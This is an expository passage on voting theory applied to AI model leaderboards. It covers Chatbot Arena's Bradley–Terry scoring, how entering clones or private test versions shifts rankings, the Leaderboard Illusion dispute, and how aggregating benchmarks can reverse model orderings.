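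The site described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to votes. The fit gives each language model a single score, much as RLHF gives each answer a reward. On the site's scale, which resembles chess ratings, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 percent of their contests. Gölz and colleagues note that the top model is in effect the Borda winner, for the same reason that fitted rewards follow Borda scores. Their bounds for the Borda rule therefore apply to the top model, so another model on the list may serve users considerably better on average than the top one.

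Suppose model A beats model B in 55 percent of contests and model C in 60 percent, while B beats C in 80 percent. If users compare all pairs equally often, B ranks first, with an average win rate of 62.5 percent to A's 57.5 percent, even though most users prefer A to B.

The choice of pairs can change this. If A and B had equal scores, the fitted model would predict that each wins 50 percent of its contests against the other and 70 percent against C. A actually does 5 points better than predicted against B and 10 points worse against C. When contests between A and B are more than twice as common as contests between either of them and C, the first difference outweighs the second and A moves into the lead.

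Chatbot Arena shows some models more often than others, particularly new ones and those near the top. This concerns Gölz and colleagues because favouring particular pairs makes RLHF's distortion unlimited. However, Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair, so every pair counts equally again. According to the site's current policy (Arena, 2026), this keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. In the example, the weighting would put B back in first place.

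But counting every pair equally makes the result depend on which models are on the list. If C had never entered, A would lead. A would also lead if B's developer added three near-identical versions of B, with an average win rate of 56 percent against B's 55. This is because each version of B would have a smaller share of its contests against C. Weighting the votes by pair cannot prevent this, since each copy creates new pairs that count in full. The repair for clones in reward learning could help, but it would again depend on the choice of similarity measure.

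### Choosing which candidates to enter

Classical voting theory worries mostly about dishonest voters. On a leaderboard, the candidates' developers also have something to gain, and they decide which models to enter. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Chatbot Arena of giving a few large companies an advantage. They analysed about two million contests and 243 models. (Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.)

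Singh and colleagues object mainly to private testing, which allowed a developer to enter several unreleased versions of a model anonymously, see their scores and publish only the best. They counted 27 such versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of many scores is on average too high.

To show this, they entered the same model twice, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of another model scored 1,097 and 1,059. They also simulated larger numbers of entries, but they report the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

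Arena, as the site's operators now call themselves, replied that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much variation between versions the researchers had assumed. In its own simulation, which started from real votes, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Arena said the gain disappears as new votes arrive after release. It also pointed out that the two scores for the same model were within each other's margins of error, and that any developer may test several versions, subject to capacity.

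A rough calculation supports a figure closer to Arena's. The same model's scores had margins of error of about 20 points. If these are the usual 95 percent margins, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high on average, which corresponds to winning 53 percent of contests instead of 50. More votes would reduce this error. It is a small difference in quality, but it can greatly affect a model's rank when four models are within 17 points of each other.

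Luck is only part of the advantage, because developers usually test versions that really differ. Arena's *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that this is harmless, since helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if the version that wins on the site is also the best elsewhere, but a developer with 27 attempts is also more likely than a rival with one to find a version that suits the site's users. The software developer Simon Willison objected that an earlier reply from Arena's operators ignored this incentive, and that hiding the other scores deprives the public of useful information.

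Singh and colleagues also tested whether developers could benefit from the prompts and votes they receive through the site. They trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. The version trained with none won 23.5 percent of contests against a fixed rival on a set of prompts taken from the site. The version trained on a mixture with 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent, but did no better on a general knowledge test. Arena objected that a language model had judged these contests, so they don't show what human voters would have done. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but the test still suggests that a developer can climb the ranking without improving the model in general.

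Removing candidates can also change the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, often without announcing it. In their simulation with four models, users' prompts gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. When one model was removed halfway through, its old results still counted but it got no new ones, and the final ranking differed from the one with all four models present throughout.

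The operators have since changed some of their rules. Under the current policy, a public list records every model withdrawn from contests. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several versions privately, but a released model's score is preliminary until it has enough new votes. The new votes address the problem of versions that scored well in private tests by luck, but developers can still choose the version that the site's users like best.

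### Benchmarks as voters

Leaderboards that combine several tests, or benchmarks, hold a different kind of election. Each benchmark acts as a voter that ranks the models by their scores. Here are invented scores for three models:

| Benchmark | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Coding | 80 | 65 | 35 |
| Law | 85 | 75 | 50 |
| Translation | 74 | 76 | 75 |
| Summaries | 68 | 70 | 69 |

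Suppose model A beats model B on three of five benchmarks, and a third model, C, is then added that comes last on three benchmarks and second on the other two. If the models are ranked by average win rate, which is the Borda rule, B now leads with seven wins in ten comparisons to A's six. Adding C reverses the order of A and B, although both are much better than C, because C finishes below B and above A on two benchmarks where all three are almost equal. Arrow's independence condition fails again, and here C's position is misleading evidence about A and B.

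Averaging the scores avoids this problem, since A averages 79.4 and B 71.2 with or without C. But the average depends on each benchmark's scale. If the translation and summary tests reported scores out of 1,200 instead of 100, B would have the higher average. A common fix is to rescale each benchmark so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Without C, this gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 2. With C, A still has 3 but B rises to almost 4, so adding the weak model again reverses the order.

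A majority vote among the benchmarks keeps A in first place, because A beats both B and C by 3 to 2. With other scores the majorities could form a cycle, and no rule based on rankings can avoid every such problem. These problems arise because the benchmarks disagree. If they all ranked the models in the same order, adding a new model could not reverse any pair, but then one benchmark would be enough to find the order. A leaderboard that covers many different skills is more informative but more sensitive to which models are on it.

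The organisers also choose which benchmarks act as voters, and this choice can change the result. Adding two more translation tests with results like the first would give B a 4 to 3 majority over A. The principle of one vote per person in public elections doesn't apply to benchmarks, whose weights should depend on what the ranking is for. A law firm, for example, has good reason to ignore the translation tests and may have little use for a single overall winner.
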